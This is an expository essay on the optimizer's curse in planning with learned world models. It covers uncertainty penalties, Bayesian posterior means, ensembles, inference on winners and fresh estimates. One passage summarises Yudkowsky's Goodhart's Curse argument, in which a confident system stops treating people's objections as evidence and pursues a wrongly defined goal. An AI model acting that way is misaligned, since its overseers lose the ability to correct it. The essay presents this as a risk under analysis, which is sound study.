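Winning gives a bidder information because they can't see the other estimates. Suppose four dealers value a diamond at $102,000, $96,000, $91,000 and $88,000, and no estimate is off by more than $10,000. If the highest bidder sees only their own estimate, they should expect the diamond to be worth $96,000 if they win. If they could see all four estimates, they would know that the value is within $10,000 of each, and so between $92,000 and $98,000. Their best estimate would then be $95,000, and they would learn nothing more about the value from winning.

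A seller can also reveal information by accepting a bid. Thaler describes an experiment in which students bid for a company worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the value and accept any bid that is at least as high. If they accept a bid of $60, the shares are worth $30 to them on average and $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses an average of $15 a share. Every positive bid loses money on average, but more than 90% of the students made one. In a version with 20 rounds and feedback, only 5 of 69 students learned to bid a dollar or less.

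A planner has no rival or seller whose behavior could reveal anything about a plan's value. It sees all its scores, which already determine which plan ranks first. It can still use them to estimate how overrated the top plan is, given that it was selected, but unlike a bidder, it doesn't have to guess at estimates it can't see. It also doesn't pay for a plan, so it has no reason to shade a score to secure a profit.

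### The same discount for every plan

Suppose a planner subtracts 3 from every score because its chosen plans usually fall short of their scores by about 3. Scores of 12 and 10 become 9 and 7. The forecast may become more accurate, but the ranking and the regret stay the same. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also leaves the ranking and the regret unchanged.

Multiplying every score by the same factor can change the behavior of planners that carry out a weighted average of plans. If the weights grow exponentially with the scores, subtracting a constant from every score has no effect, but halving the scores gives weaker plans more influence. This makes the planner less selective without correcting its overestimates.

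A constant discount does affect the comparison with an option that the planner values separately. Suppose a robot can hand its task to a human operator, and its designers know from experience that this is worth 10. Without a discount, the robot carries out the plan that scored 12. With a discount of 3, both plans' scores fall below 10 and the robot calls the operator. Calling the operator gains 1 if the better-scoring plan is truly worth 9, and loses 1 if it is worth 11. If the world model also scored calling the operator, the planner would subtract 3 from that score too, and the order would not change.

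The oil companies' method of multiplying by a factor below 1 can raise a planner's score instead of lowering it, because many planners use negative scores. If a score is minus the predicted distance from the goal, multiplying it by 0.75 turns −12 into −9, which makes the plan look better compared with an option valued separately.

### A larger discount for less certain plans

A discount can change the order of the plans only if it differs between them. The usual choice is

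discounted score = score − *k* × *u*,

where *u* is an estimate of how uncertain the plan's score is, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers often estimate *u* with an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same or overlapping data from different random starting points. The more the models' predictions differ, the higher the estimated uncertainty.

Discounting noisier estimates more can help the raffle winner, who almost always picked one of 1,000 widgets over a more valuable book because the widget estimates were noisier. If the winner subtracts three standard deviations from each estimate (3 for the book and 12 for each widget), the highest widget estimate falls from about 14 to 2 on average, while the book's falls only from 10 to 7. The chance of picking a widget drops below 1%.

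The two-error bound shows what a good enough discount guarantees. Call a plan's error minus its discount its *uncovered error*. The discounted score is then the true value plus the uncovered error, so the bound applies with uncovered errors in place of errors. If *b* is the plan with the highest true value and *c* the one with the highest discounted score, then

regret ≤ uncovered error of *c* − uncovered error of *b*.

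Now suppose the discount covers the error everywhere, meaning that no candidate's error is larger than *k* × *u* in either direction. The uncovered error of *c* is then at most 0. The error of *b* is at least −*k* × *u*, and the discount subtracts another *k* × *u*, so its uncovered error is at least −2*k* × *u*. Therefore

regret ≤ 2*k* × (uncertainty of *b*).

The chosen plan is also worth at least its discounted score. Both results hold for any number of candidates, including ones the search creates. The bound doesn't depend on the uncertainty of the bad plans. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar bound for policies, in which regret is at most twice the expected total penalty along the best policy's path.

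The bound is weak when the best plan is uncertain. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 6 with an uncertainty of 1, an unfamiliar plan is worth 10 with an uncertainty of 4, and the model scores both correctly. With *k* = 1, the discounted scores are 5 and 6, and the planner chooses the better plan. With *k* = 2, they are 4 and 2, and it chooses the familiar plan, which is worth 4 less. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a general property of such penalties, which steer the planner away from poorly covered situations, even valuable ones.

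### Plans that escape the discount

The guarantee holds only if the discount covers the error of every plan the search might find. For example, *WOMBET* (2026) proves that its penalized planner maximizes a lower bound on the true reward, but the proof assumes that the ensemble's uncertainty bounds the model's error for every state and action.

A discount that covers the model's error on almost every plan can still leave the planner choosing an overrated one. Suppose a planner compares 9,000 equally good plans. Plans whose error is covered have discounted scores no higher than their shared true value, so a single plan that the model overrates by more than the discount will outrank them all. If each plan independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being overrated by that much, the chance that there are no such plans is about 1 in 8,000.

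The search therefore favors plans that have both a large overestimate and a low estimate of uncertainty. The discount reduces the optimizer's curse but doesn't eliminate it, and the search now also selects for errors in the uncertainty estimate. Checking that estimate on recorded data may not reveal the problem, because an optimizer concentrates on model errors that are rare in the data (*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, 2026).

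Ensembles are especially likely to miss errors that all their members share. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three versions of the predictor in DINO-WM on the block-pushing task PushT and compared the versions' disagreement with the actual error in the block's predicted position. The rank correlation was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead but 0.22 by the fifteenth step of an imagined sequence. Disagreement kept growing with the number of steps, but this doesn't help a planner that compares plans of equal length, because growth common to all the plans acts like a constant discount.

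The researchers then made the simulated floor slippery partway through, so that the block kept sliding after a push. With real images as input, the error in the next prediction rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement between the versions fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A change in lighting, which did not affect how anything moved, raised disagreement to 1.13 times. Further tests suggested that disagreement failed to rise on the slippery floor because none of the versions could detect the change. Each received three images in a row but made almost no use of how the block had moved between them.

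Khan and Šiljak didn't use the ensemble to penalize a planner, and it had only three members, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model. However, the published model also didn't account for the block's motion, so longer training alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a different failure in recurrent world models, which carry a memory forward from step to step. When an imagined sequence began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement among five predictors started high but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the robot's predicted position moved further from the true one. The imagined sequences seemed to drift back toward situations that were common in training, whether or not the real robot would have ended up there. The models also overestimated the rewards. A penalty based on disagreement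 would therefore shrink as these errors grew. Khan and Šiljak did not see the same drift in DINO-WM, so the drift may depend on the type of model.

### Do uncertainty penalties work?

*MOPO* (2020) popularized such penalties in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from recorded data without trying out actions. The method subtracts an estimate of the world model's uncertainty from the reward at each imagined step. It substantially outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks, which seemed to show that the penalty protected policies from errors in the model.

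Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. With no model error left, the penalty became zero. Training then failed on most tasks, although the explanation predicted that the policies would improve. These methods simulate only a few steps and rely on a learned estimate of the value of what comes after. Some states appear only at the end of a simulated sequence, so training never corrects their estimated values, and the policy learns to reach states whose values are overestimated. The penalties had mostly been suppressing this overestimation. Their early success is therefore weak evidence that they correct errors in a world model.

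Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) provide better evidence in *Offline Robotic World Model*. They trained walking policies in a world model with five prediction heads, penalized disagreement between the heads, and tried three penalty weights on a real four-legged robot and a real humanoid. With a weight of 0.2, the robots walked unsteadily and often collided with things, although the model had predicted high rewards. They walked stably with a weight of 1.0, and stood still or barely moved with a weight of 2.0.

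The best policy for the four-legged robot scored 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the policy that had collected the data. But the penalty could not make up for poor data. The score fell to 0.59 when 60% of the training data came from the real robot, because those recordings contained few of the failures the model needed to learn about. The useful penalty weight is also specific to this model and reward, and an engineer who can't try out several policies may have no reliable way to find it.

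*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) found in simulation that a penalty of this kind also narrows the gap between the reward a policy earns in the model and the reward it actually earns. A narrower gap means less disappointment, but not necessarily a better policy.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) measured performance directly with five penalty weights. The table shows average scores (higher is better).

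| Simulated tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL benchmark (12 data sets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL benchmark (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

No penalty weight clearly improved the average score on any of the four benchmarks, and the heaviest lowered all four averages. But the effect varied widely between data sets. On one from a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also favors using no penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned their other settings without one. Even without a penalty, their method accounted for uncertainty by stopping an imagined sequence when the ensemble's disagreement exceeded the highest level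 found in the recorded data.

They use a choice between two slot machines to show how a penalty on uncertainty can hurt. The data cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times as large for the unknown machine, so a heavy penalty makes the program play the known one forever, even if the other always pays. Without a penalty, the program tries the unknown machine briefly and then settles on the better one. It loses a little if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is much better. Such a trial makes sense when a bad result does little harm and many rounds remain, but not when one bad plan could wreck a robot.

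### Predicting the chance of success

A planner can also learn from how its world model's predictions have turned out. In *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) left a world model unchanged and trained a second network to interpret its predictions. For each point on an object, this network estimates how likely the point is to actually end up in each possible place. It is trained by comparing the world model's predictions with recorded outcomes, so it can learn about errors that every member of an ensemble might share.

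The planner then scores each plan by how well these probabilities match the goal. In a task where a robot arm had to lift a block, this method succeeded in 86.3% of episodes, compared with 59.8% for scoring plans by a single predicted location for each point. In one example, two grasps had almost the same predicted locations, but the network predicted a 38% chance that one of them would leave the block on the table. The planner that used single locations chose that grasp, which failed.

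The researchers also tried the expected squared distance from the goal, which equals the squared distance from the goal to the average predicted location plus the variance of the predicted location. Minimizing it therefore amounts to subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the score. Planning this way succeeded in only 76.5% of the same episodes. In another set, where the goal was lower, it succeeded in 24.5%, compared with 69.6% for the method that used the full probabilities.

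A variance penalty can rank plans wrongly because it depends on how far from the goal a failure lands as well as on how likely failure is. Suppose one plan reaches the goal 90% of the time and otherwise misses by 10 centimeters, while another always misses by 3 centimeters. Their expected squared distances are 10 and 9, so the penalty ranks the second plan higher even though it never reaches the goal.

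The network's estimated chances of lifting the block closely matched the results of 5,117 plans run in a simulator. In theory, though, its training makes the probabilities accurate only for actions like those in the recorded data. A search that moves far enough from those actions could still find plans that are more likely to fail than the network estimates.

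## Conditioning on selection

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to apply Bayes' rule rather than penalize uncertainty. The analyst begins with a prior distribution, which gives the probabilities of different true values before the study. Bayes' rule combines it with the estimates to produce a posterior distribution, which gives the probabilities after the study. A project's posterior mean is the average of its true value under the posterior. Smith and Winkler advise choosing the project with the highest posterior mean and using that mean as the forecast.

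The earlier analyst has estimates of 1 and 2 for two projects, one worth 0 and the other worth 1. The odds are *e* to 1 that the project with the higher estimate is the one worth 1. That is a probability of 0.73, so the project's posterior mean is also 0.73. The analyst still chooses it, but forecasts 0.73 instead of 2. Over many such cases, the chosen project would be worth 1 about 73% of the time and 0 otherwise, so the forecast would be right on average.

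### Why posterior means don't disappoint

Let *D* stand for everything the analyst knows when choosing, including all the estimates. The posterior mean of project *i* is the average of its true value given *D*. The proof that choosing the highest one brings no expected disappointment has three steps:

1. Once *D* is fixed, so are all the posterior means. The chosen project is then one particular project, say number 7.
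2. Given *D*, the true value of project 7 averages exactly its posterior mean, by definition. The expected disappointment given *D* is therefore zero.
3. This holds for every possible *D*, so the expected disappointment is also zero over all of them.

An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the estimates that a given true value could produce. Choosing the highest estimate favors the inflated ones, so the chosen estimate tends to be too high. A posterior mean is instead right on average over all the true values that could lie behind the given estimates. The choice depends only on *D*, so it can't favor some of those true values over others, and the posterior mean stays right on average after the choice.

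The second step works for any choice based on *D*, even choosing the project with the lowest posterior mean. Choosing the highest yields the most value on average, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. On average, the difference in true value between two choices equals the difference between their posterior means, and no rule can pick a project with a posterior mean above the highest. Ranking by posterior means therefore yields at least as much value, on average, as ranking by the original estimates.

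### When shrinkage changes the choice

Suppose the true values of a company's projects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. One project has an estimate of 10, with an error whose standard deviation is 1. Another has an estimate of 12, with an error whose standard deviation is 4. With normal distributions and independent errors,

posterior mean = prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean),

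where *w* is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. For the first project, *w* = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the posterior mean is 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9. For the second, *w* = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, so the posterior mean is 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.4. The analyst should choose the first project, although its estimate is lower.

An analyst who chose the second project and forecast 12 should expect to be disappointed by 5.6. Choosing the first and forecasting 9 brings no expected disappointment, but it could still be a mistake, because there is about a 10% chance that the second project is truly better. The expected regret is 0.09.

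Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it moves every estimate toward the prior mean. If all the estimates are equally precise and share a prior mean and variance, they all shrink by the same factor and their order stays the same. Shrinkage raises estimates below the prior mean, whereas an uncertainty penalty only lowers estimates. With the same prior, a noisy estimate of 1 becomes 4.2 and a precise estimate of 2 becomes 2.6, so the analyst should prefer the option with the noisier estimate.

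### A million options

The proof holds for any number of options. In the earlier example, where true values and errors both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, half of the highest estimate is error on average, whether there are ten options or a million. An analyst with the right prior halves every estimate, which gives the right forecast in both cases without a further correction for the longer list.

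The errors needn't be independent either, as long as the posterior accounts for their correlation. Suppose the company with three plans for one oil field learns that the first plan, forecast at $80 million, is worth $50 million. If all the errors come from the shared oil estimate, the posterior means of the other two plans also fall by $30 million, from $90 million to $60 million and from $100 million to $70 million.

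The list also doesn't have to be fixed in advance, as it does in the theorem about unbiased scores. The training data, the current observation and the planner's random draws together determine which plan the search returns. The random draws carry no information about the world, so that plan's posterior mean is still right on average, even if the search stops early or returns a plan that isn't the best.

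### Averaging over world models

For a planner, the matching score is a plan's value averaged over the posterior distribution of world models. If *w* now stands for a possible world, the score of plan *a* is

score(*a*) = sum over all *w* of (probability of *w* given the data) × (value of *a* in *w*).

Suppose a car's training data leave a 60% chance that the road grips well and a 40% chance that it is slippery. Braking late is worth 9 on a good road and −6 on a slippery one, while braking early is worth 7 and 6 respectively. A planner that uses only the more probable world brakes late. A planner that averages over both worlds brakes early, because the average is 6.6 for braking early and 3.0 for braking late. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, warns that acting on a single best-fitting model ignores this uncertainty and makes disappointment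 more likely.

The planner has to average the values, not the predicted states. If a pedestrian steps left in half of the possible worlds and right in the other half, the average position is in the middle, where the pedestrian never is.

Ni and colleagues built a method on this principle. They trained 100 world models on the same recorded data, gave each a probability of 1/100, and trained a policy to earn the highest average reward across them. Each imagined sequence uses one model from start to finish, so a road that is slippery at the first step stays slippery. The policy also uses its past observations to infer which world it is in.

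In principle, then, Smith and Winkler's remedy still works when the choice is among a vast space of plans rather than a few projects. It requires a prior that gives the true world a suitable probability, a posterior that is correct even for unfamiliar plans, and enough computing power to calculate that posterior.

### A true world outside the prior

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the proof averages over true values twice, first under the analyst's prior to calculate the posterior means, and then under the distribution that the true values actually come from to calculate the average outcome. The two averages agree only if the prior matches that distribution. With an extremely wide prior, the posterior means barely differ from the original estimates, and nearly all of the disappointment remains.

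In the example with a million options, suppose the analyst believes that true values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1. The analyst then multiplies each estimate by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the expected disappointment is 2.06. With ten options, the same mistake leads to an expected disappointment of 0.65.

Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, in which the analyst is also uncertain about the prior mean and learns about it from the estimates. Each estimate then shrinks toward a blend of the analyst's initial guess and the average of all the estimates. This helps if the options resemble one another. A planner could learn a prior from thousands of scores in the same way, but the scores of familiar plans may be a poor guide to unfamiliar ones.

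A more serious problem arises when the prior gives the true world zero probability. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome rises steadily from 0 to 100 as a dose increases from 0 to 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data on random doses fits a straight line through zero. The line is accurate for nearly all doses, with a typical error of about 6, but it predicts 99.5 at a dose of 1, so the analyst chooses that dose and gets 0.

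A Bayesian analyst whose prior allowed only straight lines would do the same. With unlimited data, the posterior would concentrate on this one line, so the analyst would have no uncertainty to average over and would not shrink the estimates.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to 43 places in the United States, in a world where no assignment could raise expected employment. Methods that chose assignments with a predictive model, and then evaluated them with model predictions, still showed gains of about 60%. These methods were not Bayesian, but the experiment shows that bias in ordinary, fairly accurate models can produce large false gains when someone optimizes against their predictions.

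Widening the prior to include departures from the model creates another difficulty. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2024) studies what happens when an economic model is wrong but researchers know the distribution of the data perfectly. For some priors about how the model is wrong, the posterior concentrates on the parameter values that make the model fit best. Seemingly small changes to those priors can prevent this, so researchers with identical data can reach different posteriors and make different decisions, and more data can't resolve the disagreement.

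### Plans without coverage

Where the training data contain nothing relevant, the posterior is the same as the prior. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves a simple version of this for neural networks. In a standard set of images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels always have the value 0 (black). The network multiplies pixels by adjustable numbers called weights, so the weights for the corner pixels have no effect on its predictions for the training images. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior equals their prior.

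This is harmless until the network receives an image with bright corners. It then multiplies the bright pixels by effectively random numbers. Ordinary training finds a single best set of weights and usually pushes unused ones toward zero, so a network trained that way ignores the corners.

The effect can be large. On a set of photographs, averaging over an accurate approximation of the posterior beat a single network's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points when the test images resembled the training images. When the researchers heavily pixelated the test images, the average was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%.

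This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the prior was a bell curve for each weight, chosen for convenience, and nobody believed that bright corners should change a digit's identity. Izmailov and colleagues improved the results with a prior that kept weights small in directions where the training images didn't vary. Their experiments were on image recognition, but a planner may be even more exposed to the problem, because its search can select for unfamiliar cases. *AISC team report* similarly argues that the best actions usually lie away from the data, so an agent must rely heavily on its prior.

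Ni and colleagues' results fit this concern. For data sets with medium-quality behavior, their method was among the best on 5 of 7 with moderate coverage but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. It was among the best on 5 of 11 data sets with low-quality behavior, where the policy had more to gain from trying something new.

### What an ensemble approximates

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a large neural network. Izmailov and colleagues used a method that approximates it closely, but even for small image networks each calculation took hours on eight specialized processors. Researchers therefore usually train an ensemble and treat its members as equally probable worlds.

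An ensemble captures some of the ways different models can fit the same data. It leaves out worlds that this kind of network can't represent or that training never reaches, and equal weights may not match the members' true probabilities. If all the members share a mistake, as they did on the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's experiment, averaging doesn't remove it.

A small ensemble also brings back sampling error. Suppose the members were independent draws from the correct posterior, and a plan's value had a standard deviation of 10 across possible worlds. The average of five members would typically miss the plan's posterior mean by about 4.5, and the average of 100 by 1. A search would then favor plans that happen to do well in the sampled worlds.

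Ni and colleagues found that larger ensembles did better. On 12 data sets of simulated walking and running, the average score was 80.1 with 100 models, 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five. The comparison somewhat favors the largest ensemble, because the researchers tuned their other settings with 100 models.

A more exact posterior isn't necessarily safer. In Izmailov and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of ten ordinary networks beat the more exact Bayesian average on most kinds of corrupted images. If the posterior itself is wrong, approximating it well doesn't correct it, and tests on recorded data may not reveal the error. For example, *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) measures how far the posterior is from the truth only on states and actions that the data cover.

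### How search magnifies a fault in the prior

A plan's *fault* is the score it received minus the posterior mean it would have received under a correct prior. The expected disappointment is the average fault of the chosen plan. By choosing the highest score, the planner selects for large faults, just as it selected for large errors before.

In the earlier set of 9,000 plans, errors have a standard deviation of 10 for the unfamiliar 1% and 1 for the rest. We assume that the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the planner's prior matches this distribution. But the planner wrongly treats every estimate as having an error standard deviation of 1, so it halves them all. For a plan picked at random, this causes no disappointment on average.

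But the highest estimate, about 25 on average, nearly always belongs to one of the 1% of plans that are unfamiliar, so the planner picks that plan and forecasts a value of about 12. It should have divided the estimate by 101, because the error variance for unfamiliar plans is 100 times the variance of the true values. The chosen plan is therefore worth about 0.25 on average, while the best-looking familiar plan would have been worth about 2.7.

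*Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) gives a version of the two-error bound that allows for an imperfect search. If every score is within ε of its correct posterior mean, and the search finds a plan whose score is within δ of the highest, the expected loss compared with the best available choice is at most 2ε + δ. A better search reduces only δ, and the ε bound has to hold for every plan the search could return.

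Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes a similar argument about what he calls Goodhart's Curse. The name combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He argues that a powerful search for options that score highly on a proxy for our true values will tend to find options whose scores are too high. The Bayesian correction solves this problem only if the prior and the estimated variances are right. If they contain a large flaw anywhere, a search over a wide enough space will tend to find it.

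Yudkowsky also considers a system that is uncertain about its goal. Suppose its designers define the goal as whatever human brains want most, and the system starts out knowing little about brains. It treats people's objections as evidence about the goal, and its uncertainty makes it cautious. Once it has studied brains thoroughly, objections no longer change its estimate. Bayesian learning only corrects its estimate of the goal as defined, so if the definition is wrong, for example because it favors giving everyone an addictive drug, the system will confidently pursue the wrong goal.

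A planner has the same problem on a smaller scale if its scoring rule is wrong. Bakshi and Bose's simulated robot arm failed to open a drawer even though its planner used the true physics, so averaging over possible physics would not have helped. The planner would also have needed a posterior over possible scoring rules.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an essay on the same question, challenges the idea that averaging several slightly wrong hypotheses is much safer than using one. Suppose a planner assigns a probability of 0.4 to the true world. One plan is worth 5 in every world, while another is worth −5 in the true world and 12 in the others. The second plan has the higher average, 5.2, so the planner chooses it and ends up with 10 less than the first plan would have given.

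If 0.4 is the right probability, this is a reasonable gamble. The plan falls short of its forecast by 10.2 in four worlds out of ten and exceeds it by 6.8 in the other six, which averages to zero. But a fleet of cars drives in only one world, where the same shortfall can recur at every similar junction. The theorem guarantees an average over possible worlds, which can differ greatly from the average over many decisions in the actual world.

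The essay's author suggests in a later comment that hypotheses fitted to the same data will tend to agree, so a plan is less likely to do well under most of them and terribly under another. For a planner, this argument is strongest in situations the world model covers, where it is least needed.

### Correcting the winner without a prior

Some statisticians do without a prior by using methods whose guarantees hold whatever the true values are. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018) consider someone who picks the best-performing treatment in a trial and wants to know how good it really is. In their conditional method, they consider only the estimates the treatment could have had, given that it won.

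Suppose two treatments have estimates with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The winner's estimate is 2 and the runner-up's is 1. Given the runner-up's estimate, the winner's must have been above 1, so its distribution is a bell curve cut off below 1. The method finds the true value for which 2 would be the median of this truncated curve. The result is equally likely to be too high or too low, even when we count only the trials this treatment wins.

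| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate for a winner at 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 |
| 1.9 | −4.8 |

The correction is almost zero for a clear winner but can be very large after a near tie, because a much worse treatment, on the rare occasions when it wins, typically has an estimate just above the cutoff. A Bayesian with a known prior and independent errors would give the winner the same posterior mean in all four rows, because the runner-up's estimate adds no information about the winner's true value.

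Andrews and colleagues also describe projection intervals, which are wide enough to cover the true values of all the candidates at once. With independent normal errors, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate if there is one candidate, 2.80 if there are ten and about 5.45 if there are a million. Their hybrid method combines projection and conditional intervals, and in their simulations its intervals were usually shorter than either.

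They applied their corrections to an experiment on charitable giving, where the corrected estimates for the best treatment fell below the conventional confidence interval. They also studied selecting neighborhoods that offer children good economic prospects. Earlier researchers had used empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the same data. In simulations based on those data, empirical Bayes reduced the bias but didn't remove it, because a normal prior didn't match the distribution of true effects.

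These methods evaluate a choice without improving it. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares several corrections and finds that none is best for every purpose. To minimize regret, it recommends choosing by the uncorrected estimates. Two newer methods are designed to give shorter confidence intervals. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) concentrates precision on the winner and its close rivals, and *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds randomness to the selection.

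Andrews and colleagues' methods require a finite list of candidates and the covariance of their errors. The conditional method also requires working out exactly which estimates would have led to the same choice. This is simple when the highest of ten estimates wins, but harder when a planner's search reaches its choice through thousands of earlier scores. Projection intervals don't depend on how the search made its choice, as long as the list includes every plan it could have returned. Both methods assume that the estimates are unbiased, but a world model's scores may be biased.

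### Choosing a policy that can pass a test

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) changes how to choose a policy for assigning treatments to people according to their characteristics. Before choosing a policy, the method predicts how much it would improve on current practice and how convincingly a later test could confirm the improvement. It measures the second by the expected *z*-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error. A policy with an expected improvement of 10 and a standard error of 8 has a *z*-score of 1.25. Another with an improvement of 6 and a standard error of 2 has a *z*-score of 3, and a cautious decision-maker might prefer it.

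The test uses separate data from people who received treatments at random, with known probabilities. It gives more weight to people who received what the new policy would have assigned. If the policy always gives a treatment that only one person in ten received, each of those people counts ten times and everyone else is left out. The estimate for a policy very different from past practice therefore relies on few people and has a large standard error. The policies with the highest *z*-scores stay close to past practice and assign treatments by adjusted probabilities.

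This method doesn't need a list of policies, because it can vary the probabilities continuously, but each person must have had some chance of receiving each treatment. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) also corrects optimistic forecasts without a list, but it assumes that past data show what any decision would have earned. For example, a shop that has recorded daily demand can calculate the profit from any order size, but a recording of a robot's movements doesn't show what other movements would have done.

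For long plans, the weighting test has too little data. If a robot had chosen at random among five actions at each of ten steps, a particular plan would appear on average once in 9,765,625 recordings. With continuous throttle and steering, an exact match would essentially never occur.

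## Fresh estimates and post-audits

The highest of several estimates tends to be too high because overestimating an option makes it more likely to rank first. A new estimate made after the choice avoids this bias because its error didn't affect which option was chosen. A company can therefore order a second study of its chosen project before committing to it. It can also wait for the outcome and use any shortfall to correct its next forecast.

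### A second study of the winner

Suppose the analyst with three projects, each truly worth 0, orders a new study of the recommended one. The new estimate is unbiased, and its error is independent of the earlier errors. The first estimate of the recommended project averages 0.85, but the second averages 0, the true value. This correction doesn't require a prior, and it works however many projects were on the list and however noisy the first estimates were. The same holds for a plan that a search picked from millions.

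The forecast should use the new estimate alone, unless the analyst has a prior and can use Bayes' rule to combine it with both estimates. Simply averaging the two estimates leaves half of the bias, so the forecast is 0.42 too high.

A new estimate is also unbiased only if it plays no part in the choice. Suppose the company drops any project whose second study comes out below 1 and orders a study of another project instead. If every project is truly worth 0, the company will study about six before one passes, and the estimate that passes will be too high by 1.5 on average. Using the new studies to choose may still improve the choice, because they add information, but the company then needs another study for an unbiased forecast.

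A planner can easily make this mistake, because rescoring a plan takes so little compute. If it checks its final plan with a second world model and searches again whenever the second model gives a low score, it will end up with a plan that both models score too highly. The second model can provide a fresh estimate only if its scores don't influence any round of the search.

The second model's errors must also be independent of the first's, which they won't be if both models learned from the same data. Suppose the recordings contain only three cases of late braking, and all three cars happened to stop in time. Both models will probably learn that late braking works. If the two models' errors on the same plan are normally distributed with the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.9, the second model repeats 90% of the first model's error on average. For the best-scoring of 9,000 equally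 good plans, with errors independent from one plan to another, the first model's score is too high by 3.83 standard deviations on average, and the second model's by about 3.4.

Training the two models on separate recordings makes their chance errors independent, but it leaves each model with less data. In the example with true values of −1, 0 and 1, choosing with half the data doubles the variance of the analyst's errors and raises the expected regret from 0.32 to 0.47. Both models will also misjudge wet roads if nobody recorded any. A trial on a test track doesn't share these errors, and neither does a simulator that engineers built without the recordings, although the simulator will have its own errors.

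### Double estimation

The best-known use of this idea is in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In Q-learning, a standard method, the program keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After an action, it updates that action's estimate using the reward it received plus the highest estimate in the new state. That highest estimate tends to be too high, and the update passes the excess back to the earlier state, where it can raise the highest estimate there too.

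In 2010, the computer scientist Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates and updates one, picked at random, after each action. It uses one set to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value.

For the three projects worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate averages 1.22. Valuing the chosen project with a second set of equally noisy, independent estimates lowers the average to 0.68. That is the right forecast for the chosen project, but Q-learning needs the value of the best project, which is 1, so double estimation replaces an overestimate with an underestimate.

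A later version for deep neural networks took the second value from an older copy of the same network. The copy had learned from much of the same experience, so its errors weren't independent of the network's, and the change reduced the overestimates but didn't eliminate them.

### What a post-audit corrects

A post-audit uses outcomes instead of a second estimate. In the earlier example with three equally good projects and estimation errors with a standard deviation of $10 million, the chosen project falls short of its forecast by $8.5 million on average. A company that makes such choices regularly can measure the average shortfall and subtract it from the next forecast, without knowing what caused it. It can't learn much from one project, because the shortfall has a standard deviation of about $7.5 million even before luck affects the outcome. The average over 25 projects has a standard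 error of $1.5 million.

As Thaler recounts, Capen, Clapp and Campbell opened their article on the winner's curse by reporting that several major oil companies had reviewed their results in areas where leases went to the highest sealed bid. Since 1950, investments in the Gulf of Mexico had returned "something less than the local credit union".

The correction is valid only if the next project is comparable to the audited ones. Even experienced people may fail to carry a lesson from one setting to another. Thaler describes a laboratory auction in which managers from construction firms did no better than students, although their firms bid for contracts all the time. The experimenters concluded that the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but didn't apply in the laboratory.

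The company must also keep choosing projects in the same way. If it starts comparing 30 projects instead of three, the expected shortfall rises from $8.5 million to $20.4 million, and the old correction will be too small.

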